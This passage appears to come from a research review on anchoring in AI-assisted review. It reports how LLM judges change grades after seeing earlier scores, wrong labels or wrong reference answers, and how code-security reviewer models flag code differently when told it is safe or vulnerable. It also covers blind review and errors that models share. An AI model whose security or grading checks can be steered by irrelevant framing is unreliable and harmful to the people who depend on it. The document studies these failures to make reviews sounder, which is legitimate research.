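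The experiment also can't show that the score itself caused the drop. The prompts that gave a score also gave an attempt number and arranged the history differently, and a judge may rate a text lower when told it is a fourth attempt. A prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number would help separate these causes.

### Messages with a known correct label

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. A smaller model had already classified the messages, getting 219 right and 222 wrong.

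GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the smaller model's mistakes when it didn't see the old label, and 11.3% when it did. When it saw a revision note without the label, it corrected 23.0%. The researchers also took the 219 messages that the smaller model had classified correctly and attached one of the two wrong labels to each at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with one. Of the 167 it had classified correctly without a label, it switched 17 to the wrong label it was shown.

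Every label in these tests was wrong, like the diagnoses shown to dermatopathologists who had been right without them, so following a label could only do harm. In ordinary use, GPT-4.1 would also see correct labels. Without labels, it judged 215 of the 441 messages correctly, almost the same number as the smaller model, so giving the labels some weight was reasonable.

By a rough calculation, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy might hardly change if it saw the smaller model's real label for every message. On the 222 messages the smaller model misclassified, seeing the wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's correct answers from 48 to 25, a loss of 23. It also raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the smaller model from 146 messages to 181, an increase equal to 46% of the messages on which they had disagreed. On the other 219 messages, GPT-4.1 made 52 mistakes on its own. If correct labels had the same effect as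 wrong ones, they would fix about 24 of those mistakes, roughly offsetting the 23 lost answers.

A company that uses GPT-4.1 to find the smaller model's mistakes would find only half as many, but, as with the panels of pathologists, steady accuracy would hide this.

The randomly chosen wrong labels swayed GPT-4.1 much less, raising agreement from 25 messages to 41, or 8% of those on which it had disagreed with the label. This is probably because a model's real mistakes are more plausible than random labels. A test with random errors may therefore understate how often a judge accepts errors in practice.

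### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to GPT-4.1's prompt. In one, they told the model to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. In the other, they warned it not to let earlier scores, attempt numbers or revision notes influence its judgment.

| | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: average score, no history | 4.25 | 4.46 | 4.50 |
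| Summary: average score, with an earlier score | 3.82 | 3.83 | 4.04 |
| 222 misclassified messages: correct, no label | 21.6% | 36.9% | 29.7% |
| 222 misclassified messages: correct, old wrong label shown | 11.3% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Other 219 messages: correct, no label | 76.3% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| Other 219 messages: correct, random wrong label shown | 68.5% | 62.6% | 74.4% |

Neither change reduced the drop in the summary's score, which was 0.43 points with the plain prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. The warning did make GPT-4.1 give almost the same grade after an earlier score of 1.0 as after a 3.9, so someone who compared only those two grades would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

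The warning helped more with the messages. On the 219 that the smaller model had classified correctly, a wrong label no longer lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy, although the interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. It switched 7 of its 163 correct answers to the wrong label, compared with 17 of 167 under the plain prompt. But on the 222 misclassified messages, the old label still lowered its accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 10 under the plain prompt.

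Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 find more of the smaller model's mistakes whether or not it saw the old label, but also made it less accurate on the other messages. The reasoning didn't clearly protect against wrong labels, since GPT-4.1 changed 20 of its 149 correct answers to the wrong label it was shown. One likely reason is that the label is already in the prompt when the model starts to reason.

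These results come from one model, one summary and one company's messages, so another judge might respond differently to the same warning. All eight models in the main experiment date from 2024 or 2025, and that experiment used only one text for each task. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend either change for general use. As a direct safeguard, they propose leaving the history out of the prompt when the judge doesn't need it.

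### Wrong reference answers

Information is harder to leave out when the judge needs it to grade. Many model judges receive a reference answer, similar to an exam's answer key. Unlike an earlier score, the reference comes with an instruction to grade against it. A judge that gives a wrong grade because its reference is wrong may therefore be following its prompt.

Wrong references are common enough to matter. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. The team corrected these, wrote 160 new questions on business and finance, and had analysts mark 1,200 answers from six models. They then compared the judges' marks with the analysts', using Cohen's kappa:

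kappa = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge and the analysts agree on 80% of answers, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. The next table covers the questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly.

| Reference answer in the judge's prompt | Agreement with analysts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
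| Correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

When given a wrong reference, the judges marked many correct answers as incorrect. A reference from a different question did not have this effect, so the judges were responding to the reference's content about the question, not merely to extra text.

Withholding references would usually be a poor remedy. GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer was 0.21 without a reference and 0.67 with one written by a person. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the analysts more with these references (0.63) than GPT-4o did without them (0.48). The figures in the table suggest that almost half of the references would have to be wrong before judges did better with none, although this is approximate because kappa values don't average exactly. A judge can write its own reference,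 but *Do Before You Judge* (2025) warns that a judge confident in a wrong answer will then penalise correct ones.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the opposite problem, because many judges did not follow a wrong reference. They replaced the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they were given. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the wrong reference and one that was true.

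A judge scored 100% if it always followed the reference, 50% if it rejected everything, and 0% if it ignored the reference and graded by the correct answer. The table gives the scores for science questions. When the references were correct, all five of these judges scored above 90%.

| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
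| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think (reasoning) | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |

Judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the wrong reference. A judge that also rejects the true answer for not matching the reference scores 50%, close to the results for GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B with random references.

The two studies' results may differ because of how well the judges could answer the questions themselves. Krumdick and colleagues put small errors into worked solutions to difficult problems, where a judge often has no firm answer of its own, while Lee and colleagues used facts that the judges could probably recall correctly. The judges in Lee and colleagues' study also resisted wrong references more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which fits the earlier finding that models hold on to answers they are confident about. When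 a wrong reference matched the judge's own answer, the judge followed it almost as reliably as a true one, so a judge is least likely to detect a mistake in the answer key when it would have made the same mistake.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects here too. On science questions, a random wrong reference lowered GPT-4o's score by 49 points with the standard prompt and by 66 with step-by-step reasoning. With a plausible wrong reference, reasoning reduced the loss from 22 points to 18. A stronger instruction to follow the reference cut the loss from 49 points to 34 for random references but hardly helped with plausible ones.

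Lee and colleagues count following the reference answer as success, which makes sense when the question has no other standard or when the facts have changed since the judge was trained. But because GPT-5 scores almost perfectly on this measure, almost every error in the reference answers will become an error in its grades.

References can also mislead by being incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges who marked 624 answers against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. For 26 answers that counted as wrong under the references but that people judged correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges given retrieved facts instead gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right,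 but a mismatch was a reason to check the facts.

### Code described as safe or vulnerable

A reviewer can also form expectations from a description of the work. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for security flaws in 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 safe counterparts. Before each piece, the prompt included a statement that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. In a milder version, the statement was that the code had or had not passed its security checks. The statements were unrelated to whether the code was safe.

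The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of code each model flagged when the statement was alarming instead of reassuring.

| Model | Explicit verdict: vulnerable code | Explicit verdict: safe code | Security checks: vulnerable code | Security checks: safe code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +41 | +45 | +20 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 | +10 | +13 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +28 | +24 | +10 | +9 |
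| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 | +17 | +22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9 | +9 | +10 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 | +8 | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9 | −11 | 0 | −1 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9 | −14 | +22 | +22 |

Most models flagged more code after an alarming statement, but they flagged about as much extra safe code as vulnerable code. They had become more willing to raise an alarm without getting better at finding flaws. This is mostly to be expected, because the statement was unrelated to whether the code was vulnerable, and a reviewer with good reason to trust the scanner would show the same pattern. It is more worrying that models often changed a verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the real flaw in their explanations, although the prompt limited each explanation to ten words.

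The task was also very hard for these models, which probably made them easier to influence. In a related test that included descriptions of the programmer, only 49% to 55% of the code they flagged was vulnerable, compared with the 50% expected from flagging code at random.

GPT-5.2 and Mistral moved away from the explicit verdict, flagging more code when the prompt described it as safe. The verdict therefore still influenced their answers. The direction of this influence can depend on small differences in wording, since Mistral moved strongly towards the result when the prompt mentioned security checks instead.

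These effects are much larger than the 0.05-point drop that Kapetanovic and colleagues found for code reviews. But the models in that experiment graded written answers to code-review tasks, and the earlier score did not indicate whether a particular piece of code was safe.

Descriptions of the author had similar effects. In one test, the prompt attributed the code either to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, or to a newly hired junior developer. Mistral found 24 percentage points fewer of the flaws when the code was attributed to the expert. About three quarters of that gap was a drop from the neutral prompt to the expert one, so the expert description had more effect than the junior one. Describing the author as having a record of writing efficient code, which is weak evidence that the code is secure, had an even larger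 average effect on the five open models.

Similar effects occur outside programming. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models rated the same academic papers higher when they seemed to come from elite institutions. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale in which models' agreement with the same text fell from 95% to 15% when its stated source changed.

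Models also found a smaller share of flaws, by about 25 percentage points, when the prompt stressed that recognising safe code prevents delays than when it stressed that missing a flaw could lead to a breach. Almost all of the gap came from the sentence about delays, which lowered detection compared with a neutral prompt. This may be partly reasonable, because a reviewer who learns that false alarms cause delays should raise fewer of them. An organisation that wants a thorough search should therefore be careful about mentioning delays.

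A description can affect a model's reviews even when the average effect is close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found almost the same number of flaws whether the prompt said the expert or the beginner had written the code. But it caught 12 flaws only when the prompt named the beginner and 15 only when it named the expert. Shahriar and colleagues interpret these as two opposing effects that cancelled out. Some of the 27 differences could be chance, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating each prompt several times would show how many of them the description caused.

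## Can a language model assess first and compare afterwards?

Unlike a person who has read a colleague's diagnosis, a language model can go back to judging the case without it, because each call to the model (one request and one reply) starts only from the text that the software sends. An organisation can leave the proposed answer out of that text, and can run the same case both with and without it. It can also save the model's first answer in a record that later calls can't change.

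Suppose a hospital asks a model to estimate the percentage of tumour cells from a written description of a slide, and a pathologist has proposed 60.

| Call | What the prompt contains | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The description | 40, which the software saves |
| Comparison | The description, the saved 40 and the proposed 60 | 50, which the software saves beside the 40 |
| Informed (for measurement only) | The description and the proposed 60 | 54 |
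| Repeat (for measurement only) | The description, with blanks in place of the 40 and the 60 | 42 |

The blind and comparison calls form a two-step review. The informed call shows what the model answers when it sees the proposal from the start, and the repeat call shows how much its answer changes when it simply answers again. If the hospital runs each call many times, the gap between the average blind and informed answers is the effect of the 60 on this reviewer in this case.

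The blind call works only if the 60 is absent from everything the model is given, including the patient's notes and earlier messages in the same conversation. Telling the model to ignore the 60 is not the same as leaving it out, a distinction Jhang credits to Christian and Mazor (2026). Putting the case and the proposal in one prompt and asking the model to solve the case first isn't enough either, because the proposal already affects the first word of its solution.

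### Early experiments

GPT-4 sometimes misgraded answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions. They showed it each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 20 judgments, and counted a failure whenever it called a wrong answer correct.

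| How GPT-4 graded | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Graded the answers directly | 14 |
| Solved the problem first, in the same prompt | 6 |
| Received its own solution from a separate call | 3 |

When GPT-4 solved the problem in the same prompt, its solution often contained the same mistake as the answers it was grading. A solution from a separate call couldn't copy mistakes from those answers. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is convincing even in such a small test, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

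The count also leaves out any correct answers that GPT-4 rejected, and a model that grades against its own solution will reject some. Krumdick and colleagues found many mistakes in GPT-4's reference answers for the same benchmark.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used separate calls to check a model's own drafts. The model, Llama 65B, might draft a list of politicians born in New York, write checking questions such as where Hillary Clinton was born, answer them, and revise the list. The versions of the method differed in the text the model was given while it answered the questions. In the table, precision is the share of listed names that were right, and F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that also rewards finding all the right answers.

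| Version | In view when answering a checking question | Precision: lists from Wikidata | Precision: lists from Wikipedia categories | F1: short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | | 17% | 12% | 0.39 |
| Joint | The draft and the other questions | 29% | 15% | 0.46 |
| Two-step | The other questions only | 36% | 21% | |
| Factored | Nothing but the question | 32% | 22% | 0.48 |

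Hiding the draft improved the lists but barely changed the answers to short factual questions. The factored version, which answers each question in its own call, did no better on the Wikidata lists than hiding the draft alone. The two sets of list questions contain only 56 and 55 questions, so small differences between versions are weak evidence that one is better.

The checks also removed correct names. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. The model wrote its questions from the draft, so they could test what the draft contained but were unlikely to reveal what was missing.

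### Solving before grading

*Do Before You Judge* tests this more broadly, with 11 judges and 21 sets of questions. Each judge answered a question in one call. In a later call, it received its own answer as a reference, along with a weaker model's answer, and decided whether the weaker model was right. The paper compares this method with ordinary step-by-step judging, in which the judge has no reference.

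Without a reference answer, being able to solve a question helped a judge surprisingly little in judging answers to it. On MMLU Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, the judges overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. Even strong judges, such as Llama 3.1 405B, did poorly at judging wrong answers to questions they had solved themselves. The correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it correctly, adjusted for whether the weaker model was right, was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Showing judges their own answers raised this correlation by about 0.35 on average.

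Tying the verdict to the judge's own answer helps only if that answer is usually right. On MMLU Pro, the method beat step-by-step judging only for judges that could correctly answer more than about half of the questions. A judge that is right 40% of the time and accepts only answers that match its own could reject most of the correct answers it sees. According to the paper, this threshold will probably differ on other datasets.

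The grading call was not blind either. In the paper's example prompt, the judge must solve the question again before giving its verdict, and it can see both its saved answer and the other model's answer while doing so. The verdict is therefore not independent of the other model's answer, even though the saved answer is.

Some developers do the opposite and ask the judge not to solve the problem. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes a baseline prompt in which the judge checks the steps of a solution and must not write a full solution of its own, even when the given one is wrong. This can make sense for a long proof, which may be much easier to check than to find, but it leaves the judge without an independent first answer to compare with the proposed one.

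### When a model sees its own first answer

In the comparison call, the saved 40 is now in the prompt and may itself act as an anchor. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured this effect by showing or hiding a model's first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, they gave it advice that agreed with its first answer, opposed it, or was blank. They attributed the advice to another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. This adviser was invented, so the researchers could set its answers and accuracy.

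They also calculated how confident an ideal reasoner would be after the advice. When an adviser disagrees, the ideal rule is

new odds on the first answer = old odds × (1 − adviser's accuracy) / adviser's accuracy

If a model gives its answer an 80% probability of being correct, the odds are 4 to 1. If an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds fall to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1. The probability is now 63%, so the model should keep its answer.

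| Gemma 3 12B | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its answer, opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Confidence in first answer minus ideal, blank advice | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Confidence in first answer minus ideal, opposing advice | +0.09 | −0.30 |

When Gemma could see its answer and received blank advice, it never changed the answer, and its confidence was 0.21 too high on the 0-to-1 scale. When the answer was hidden, the averages imply that Gemma changed about 12% of its answers after blank advice. The repeat call in the hospital's procedure would measure this rate of change.

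It also gave far too much weight to opposing advice. With its first answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. In the example of the model that was 80% sure, a shift 2.58 times the correct size would lower its confidence to 37%, and it would switch answers.

An ideal reasoner switches to an adviser's answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's confidence in its own answer. Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60%, and 96% for one with 70%. With two options, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so Gemma's switching in that case is anchoring in the strict sense.

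After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was closer to the ideal when it could see its first answer, because its tendency to keep that answer partly offset its overreaction to the advice. This is an unreliable reason to show a model its first answer, since the relative sizes of the two faults may differ in another model or task.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was only copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, which it could always answer, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted answers and 8.8% of its own, so it wasn't only copying, but it kept about a quarter of the planted mistakes.

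Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency to stick with visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview. All of these models are now old, and most of the questions were about latitudes.

Newer models varied just as much in an experiment that comes close to comparing two-step with informed review. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used factual questions, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After a model had answered a question correctly, they had three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer and asked the model again. The model either could see its earlier answer, saw only a note that it had submitted one, or answered for the first time after the peers. The table shows how often it adopted the wrong answer.

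| Model | Own answer visible | Own answer hidden | No earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Showing a model its own earlier answer corresponds to two-step review, and giving it no earlier answer corresponds to informed review. Three of the models adopted the peers' answers less often when they could see their own earlier answer, but Llama adopted them more often. Llama also received its prompts in a different format, with the peers' answers in the user's message, which may explain the difference. Ni and Zou treat these comparisons as exploratory. The peers were always wrong, so ignoring them could only help a model.

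A model that gives in to its peers may still work out the fact behind its original answer. Ni and Zou translated models' internal values into words to look for the unstated step in the reasoning, which is Spain in the Sagrada Familia question. With the earlier answer hidden, that step ranked among the top 100 word fragments 25 to 43 percentage points more often than an unrelated name did, even as the models gave the peers' answer. This doesn't show that the models believed their original answers. When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on the internal readings was no more accurate than a vote on their stated answers after one round.

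A model's earlier answers can affect its judgment of other cases too. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a yes or a no in a model's own previous turn and found that this shifted its answer to a different question, even though the conversation contained no instruction to be consistent. If a hospital sends thirty slides through one conversation, the model's judgments of later slides could therefore depend on its earlier ones. 
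Sending each slide in a new conversation avoids this.

### Asking for several estimates

An organisation might hope to weaken an anchor by asking the model for several estimates and averaging them. Jhang tested this by asking for five estimates, each with a weight, in a single reply. In one example, a model gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul lorry and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%, almost exactly the same as its single answer.

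The five estimates come from one reply, and the model writes each with the others in view, so their errors are likely to be similar. If each estimate has an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of

*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

Averaging five independent estimates would cut the variance to 0.2 times that of a single estimate. If the estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only to 0.92 times. An anchor that raises all five estimates by ten points also raises their average by ten points.

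The results varied by model and task. Asking for five estimates greatly reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B but increased it in gpt-oss-120B, as described earlier. Jhang also tested other biases, such as whether learning an outcome changes a model's estimate of how likely it had been. Eleven of the 45 tests fixed in advance confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error.

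A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error in probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. In problems that described the same facts in two ways, it raised the error by 2.05 points and widened the gap between the answers to the two descriptions by 3.88 points. Using the weights to average estimates the model had already given, instead of taking a plain average, changed these figures by less than 0.07 points, so the request itself must have changed the estimates.

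Models that copy less don't necessarily give better answers either. In another of Jhang's experiments, answering on a smaller scale made models repeat percentages from the prompt much less often, but their probability estimates became less accurate.

Separate blind calls would at least keep the proposal and the earlier estimates out of the model's context. Averaging the replies removes some of the random variation, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

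### Mistakes that two models share

A blind review also misses an error when the reviewer makes the same one on its own. In the extreme case, the proposer and the reviewer are the same model with the same prompt and no random variation, so the blind answer is identical to the proposal and the review catches nothing.

Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two large public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

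| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. But a reviewer from another company may not be independent either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

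Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer keys, because models that correctly answer a question with a wrong key all appear to make the same mistake. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even reviewers with nothing in common would choose the same wrong option more often than if they guessed at random.

The overlap limits what a comparison can catch:

share of the proposer's mistakes caught = 1 − (share the reviewer also gets wrong × chance that the two wrong answers match)

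If a proposer makes 30 mistakes and a blind reviewer also gets 12 of those questions wrong, about 7 mistakes pass unnoticed when each pair of wrong answers has a 60% chance of matching, compared with 4 when the chance is one in three.

Kim and colleagues showed the effect on grading by using the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others, much as a model does when it solves a question first and then compares. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. The inflation was often worst for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

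Models also share errors when they rate on a scale. When 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, the differences between their ratings and people's had a correlation of roughly 0.65 across models. Averaging two such models' ratings would reduce the error variance by only about 17%, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. People's ratings are subjective, so part of that correlation may reflect quirks of the human raters.

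A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to shared mistakes, though a majority vote can also do worse than the best model because weaker models outvote it. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could tell which one without the answer key.

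Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their remaining mistakes. A more accurate reviewer can still miss fewer of the proposer's mistakes. If a better reviewer were wrong on only 8 of the 30 questions the proposer got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 80% of those, about 6 mistakes would pass unnoticed instead of 7. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers, which would show how many mistakes the two share before anyone relies on their agreement.

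## When is a blind assessment worth its cost?

A blind review catches mistakes that the reviewer doesn't share with the proposer, but it also takes time and produces objections to correct proposals. An invented example illustrates this tradeoff.

A clinic receives 1,000 proposed diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong. A blind reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. An informed reviewer accepts 30% of all proposals without examining the case and judges the rest as a blind reviewer would. The informed reviewer therefore rejects 49% of the wrong diagnoses and 7% of the right ones.

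| | Blind review | Informed review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (missed errors) | 30 | 51 | 100 |
| Right proposals rejected (false alarms) | 90 | 63 | 0 |
| All mistakes | 120 | 114 | 100 |

Informed review makes fewer mistakes than blind review, but it misses 21 more wrong diagnoses in exchange for 27 fewer false alarms. Blind review is better if a missed error costs more than 27/21, or about 1.3 times, as much as a false alarm. In general, if *w* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals a blind reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right ones, then

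break-even cost ratio = ((1 − *w*) × *f*) / (*w* × *d*)

The adoption rate cancels out of this formula. It affects how much the clinic gains or loses by switching to blind review, but not which procedure is better.

| Share of proposals wrong | Adopted unexamined in informed review | Extra errors caught by blind review | Extra false alarms | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 2.1 | 29.7 | 14.1 |
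| 5% | 30% | 10.5 | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 10% | 7 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 30% | 21 | 27 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 60% | 42 | 54 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 30% | 42 | 24 | 0.6 |

The same ratio determines whether the clinic should review at all. If a missed error is less than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, accepting every proposal without review is best. Above that threshold, blind review is best. Informed review is never the best choice in this example because the reviewer skips cases at random.

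Real reviewers may skip cases more sensibly. Suppose the 300 proposals that the informed reviewer adopts are for easy cases, and only 6 of them are wrong. Informed review then misses 34 errors and raises 61 false alarms, and blind review is better only if a missed error is more than 7 times as harmful as a false alarm. The choice between them therefore depends largely on whether reviewers can tell which proposals are safe to adopt. In the re-arrest predictions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, online workers lost accuracy partly by following the program in the wrong cases.

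### When the reviewer takes a ranking as the truth

Under some conditions, an anchored reviewer makes the result worse than no review. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* proves this for an algorithm that ranks several possible answers and shows its top few to a person, who picks one. Both follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of answers it puts in the wrong order:

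probability of a ranking ∝ e^(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

A higher φ means a more accurate ranker. Anchoring changes what the person treats as the wrong order. With an anchoring weight of *a*, the count in the formula becomes

(1 − *a*) × pairs that differ from the true order + *a* × pairs that differ from the algorithm's order

When *a* is 1, the person treats the algorithm's ranking as correct and departs from it only through random error. The pair then provably picks the best answer less often than the algorithm would alone. This holds however accurate either of them is, and for any shortlist that includes at least two answers and leaves out at least one.

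The proof matches each rescue with a blunder. In a rescue, the algorithm ranks some other answer first, but the person picks the best one. Swapping those two answers in both rankings produces a blunder, in which the algorithm ranks the best answer first and the person picks the other one. The swap makes the algorithm's ranking more likely, since the best answer moves to the top. It leaves the probability of the person's ranking unchanged, because for a fully anchored person that probability depends only on how far the ranking is from the algorithm's, and the swap doesn't change that distance. Each rescue is therefore less likely than its matching blunder.

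A person who is only partially anchored can still help. The next table applies the model to three possible diagnoses, a shortlist of two, and a φ of 1 for both the person and the algorithm. Working alone, each would pick the best diagnosis 66.5% of the time.

| Anchoring weight | Pair picks the best diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% |
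| 1 (algorithm's order taken as the truth) | 55.2% |

Here the pair beats the algorithm only if the weight is below about 0.22. In the paper's simulations with five answers, the pair can likewise do better if anchoring is weak, the shortlist is short, or both. With strong anchoring, it may be best to let the algorithm choose.

Even an independent assessment doesn't always improve accuracy. In this three-diagnosis example, if the algorithm alone would be right 70.6% of the time and an unanchored person 66.5%, the pair is right 70.5% of the time, so the person adds nothing. If the person is the more accurate of the two, the pair is right 72.0% of the time. The person's accuracy matters more than the algorithm's because the person makes the final choice.

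These results assume that the person can't choose an answer outside the shortlist, that neither ranker systematically favours a wrong answer, and that the person's choice is final. A clinic can relax the last assumption by treating a reviewer's disagreement as a reason to look again, which makes a false alarm much less harmful.

### Ways to arrange the reviews

This comparison of arrangements in the invented clinic assumes that examining a case takes five minutes, adopting a proposal takes no time, and settling a disagreement takes fifteen minutes and always gives the right answer. False alarms therefore only add time. The last row also assumes that the clinic can identify 200 risky cases that contain half of the wrong proposals.

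| Arrangement | Hours of work | Wrong proposals caught | Extra time per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed review of every case | 86 | 49 | |
| Blind review of every case | 123 | 70 | 106 minutes |
| Blind review of 100 random cases, informed review of the rest | 90 | 51 | 106 minutes |
| Blind review of the 200 riskiest cases, informed review of the rest | 95 | 59.5 | 50 minutes |

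Reviewing a random sample blind catches few errors, but it shows how often blind reviewers disagree with proposals. If the clinic can recognise risky cases, choosing those for blind review halves the cost of catching each extra error.

Where a second person already examines every case, hiding the first opinion can add very little work. In the English breast-screening data, which are observational, the two readers disagreed about 3.57% of women when the second reader was blind and 3.37% when not, a difference of two per 1,000 women. Cooper and colleagues also followed the women for three years to count cancers that screening had missed. Screening caught about 82% of cancers under either method, and blind reading correctly cleared slightly more of the women without cancer (96.9% compared with 96.7%).

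Adding a blind second reader where there was only one reader costs more. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second readers' extra recalls produced about 6.5 false alarms for each cancer found, so they are worthwhile only if finding one cancer outweighs about 6.5 false alarms.

Reviewers can save time by discussing only the cases where they disagree. Kerr and colleagues propose that a second pathologist make a diagnosis blind and talk with the first only if their diagnoses differ. Their study found blind and informed panels about equally accurate, but it didn't test this proposal. If both reviewers make the same mistake, they won't discuss it, which is a particular concern when two language models share many errors.

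Unlike in the invented clinic, the second look can also introduce errors. In the Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues describe, having a third reader settle disagreements lowered the share of cancers caught under blind reading from 83.1% to 76%, so the third readers must have dismissed some justified concerns. The share fell less under informed reading, from 75.5% to 72.7%, which reduced blind reading's advantage.

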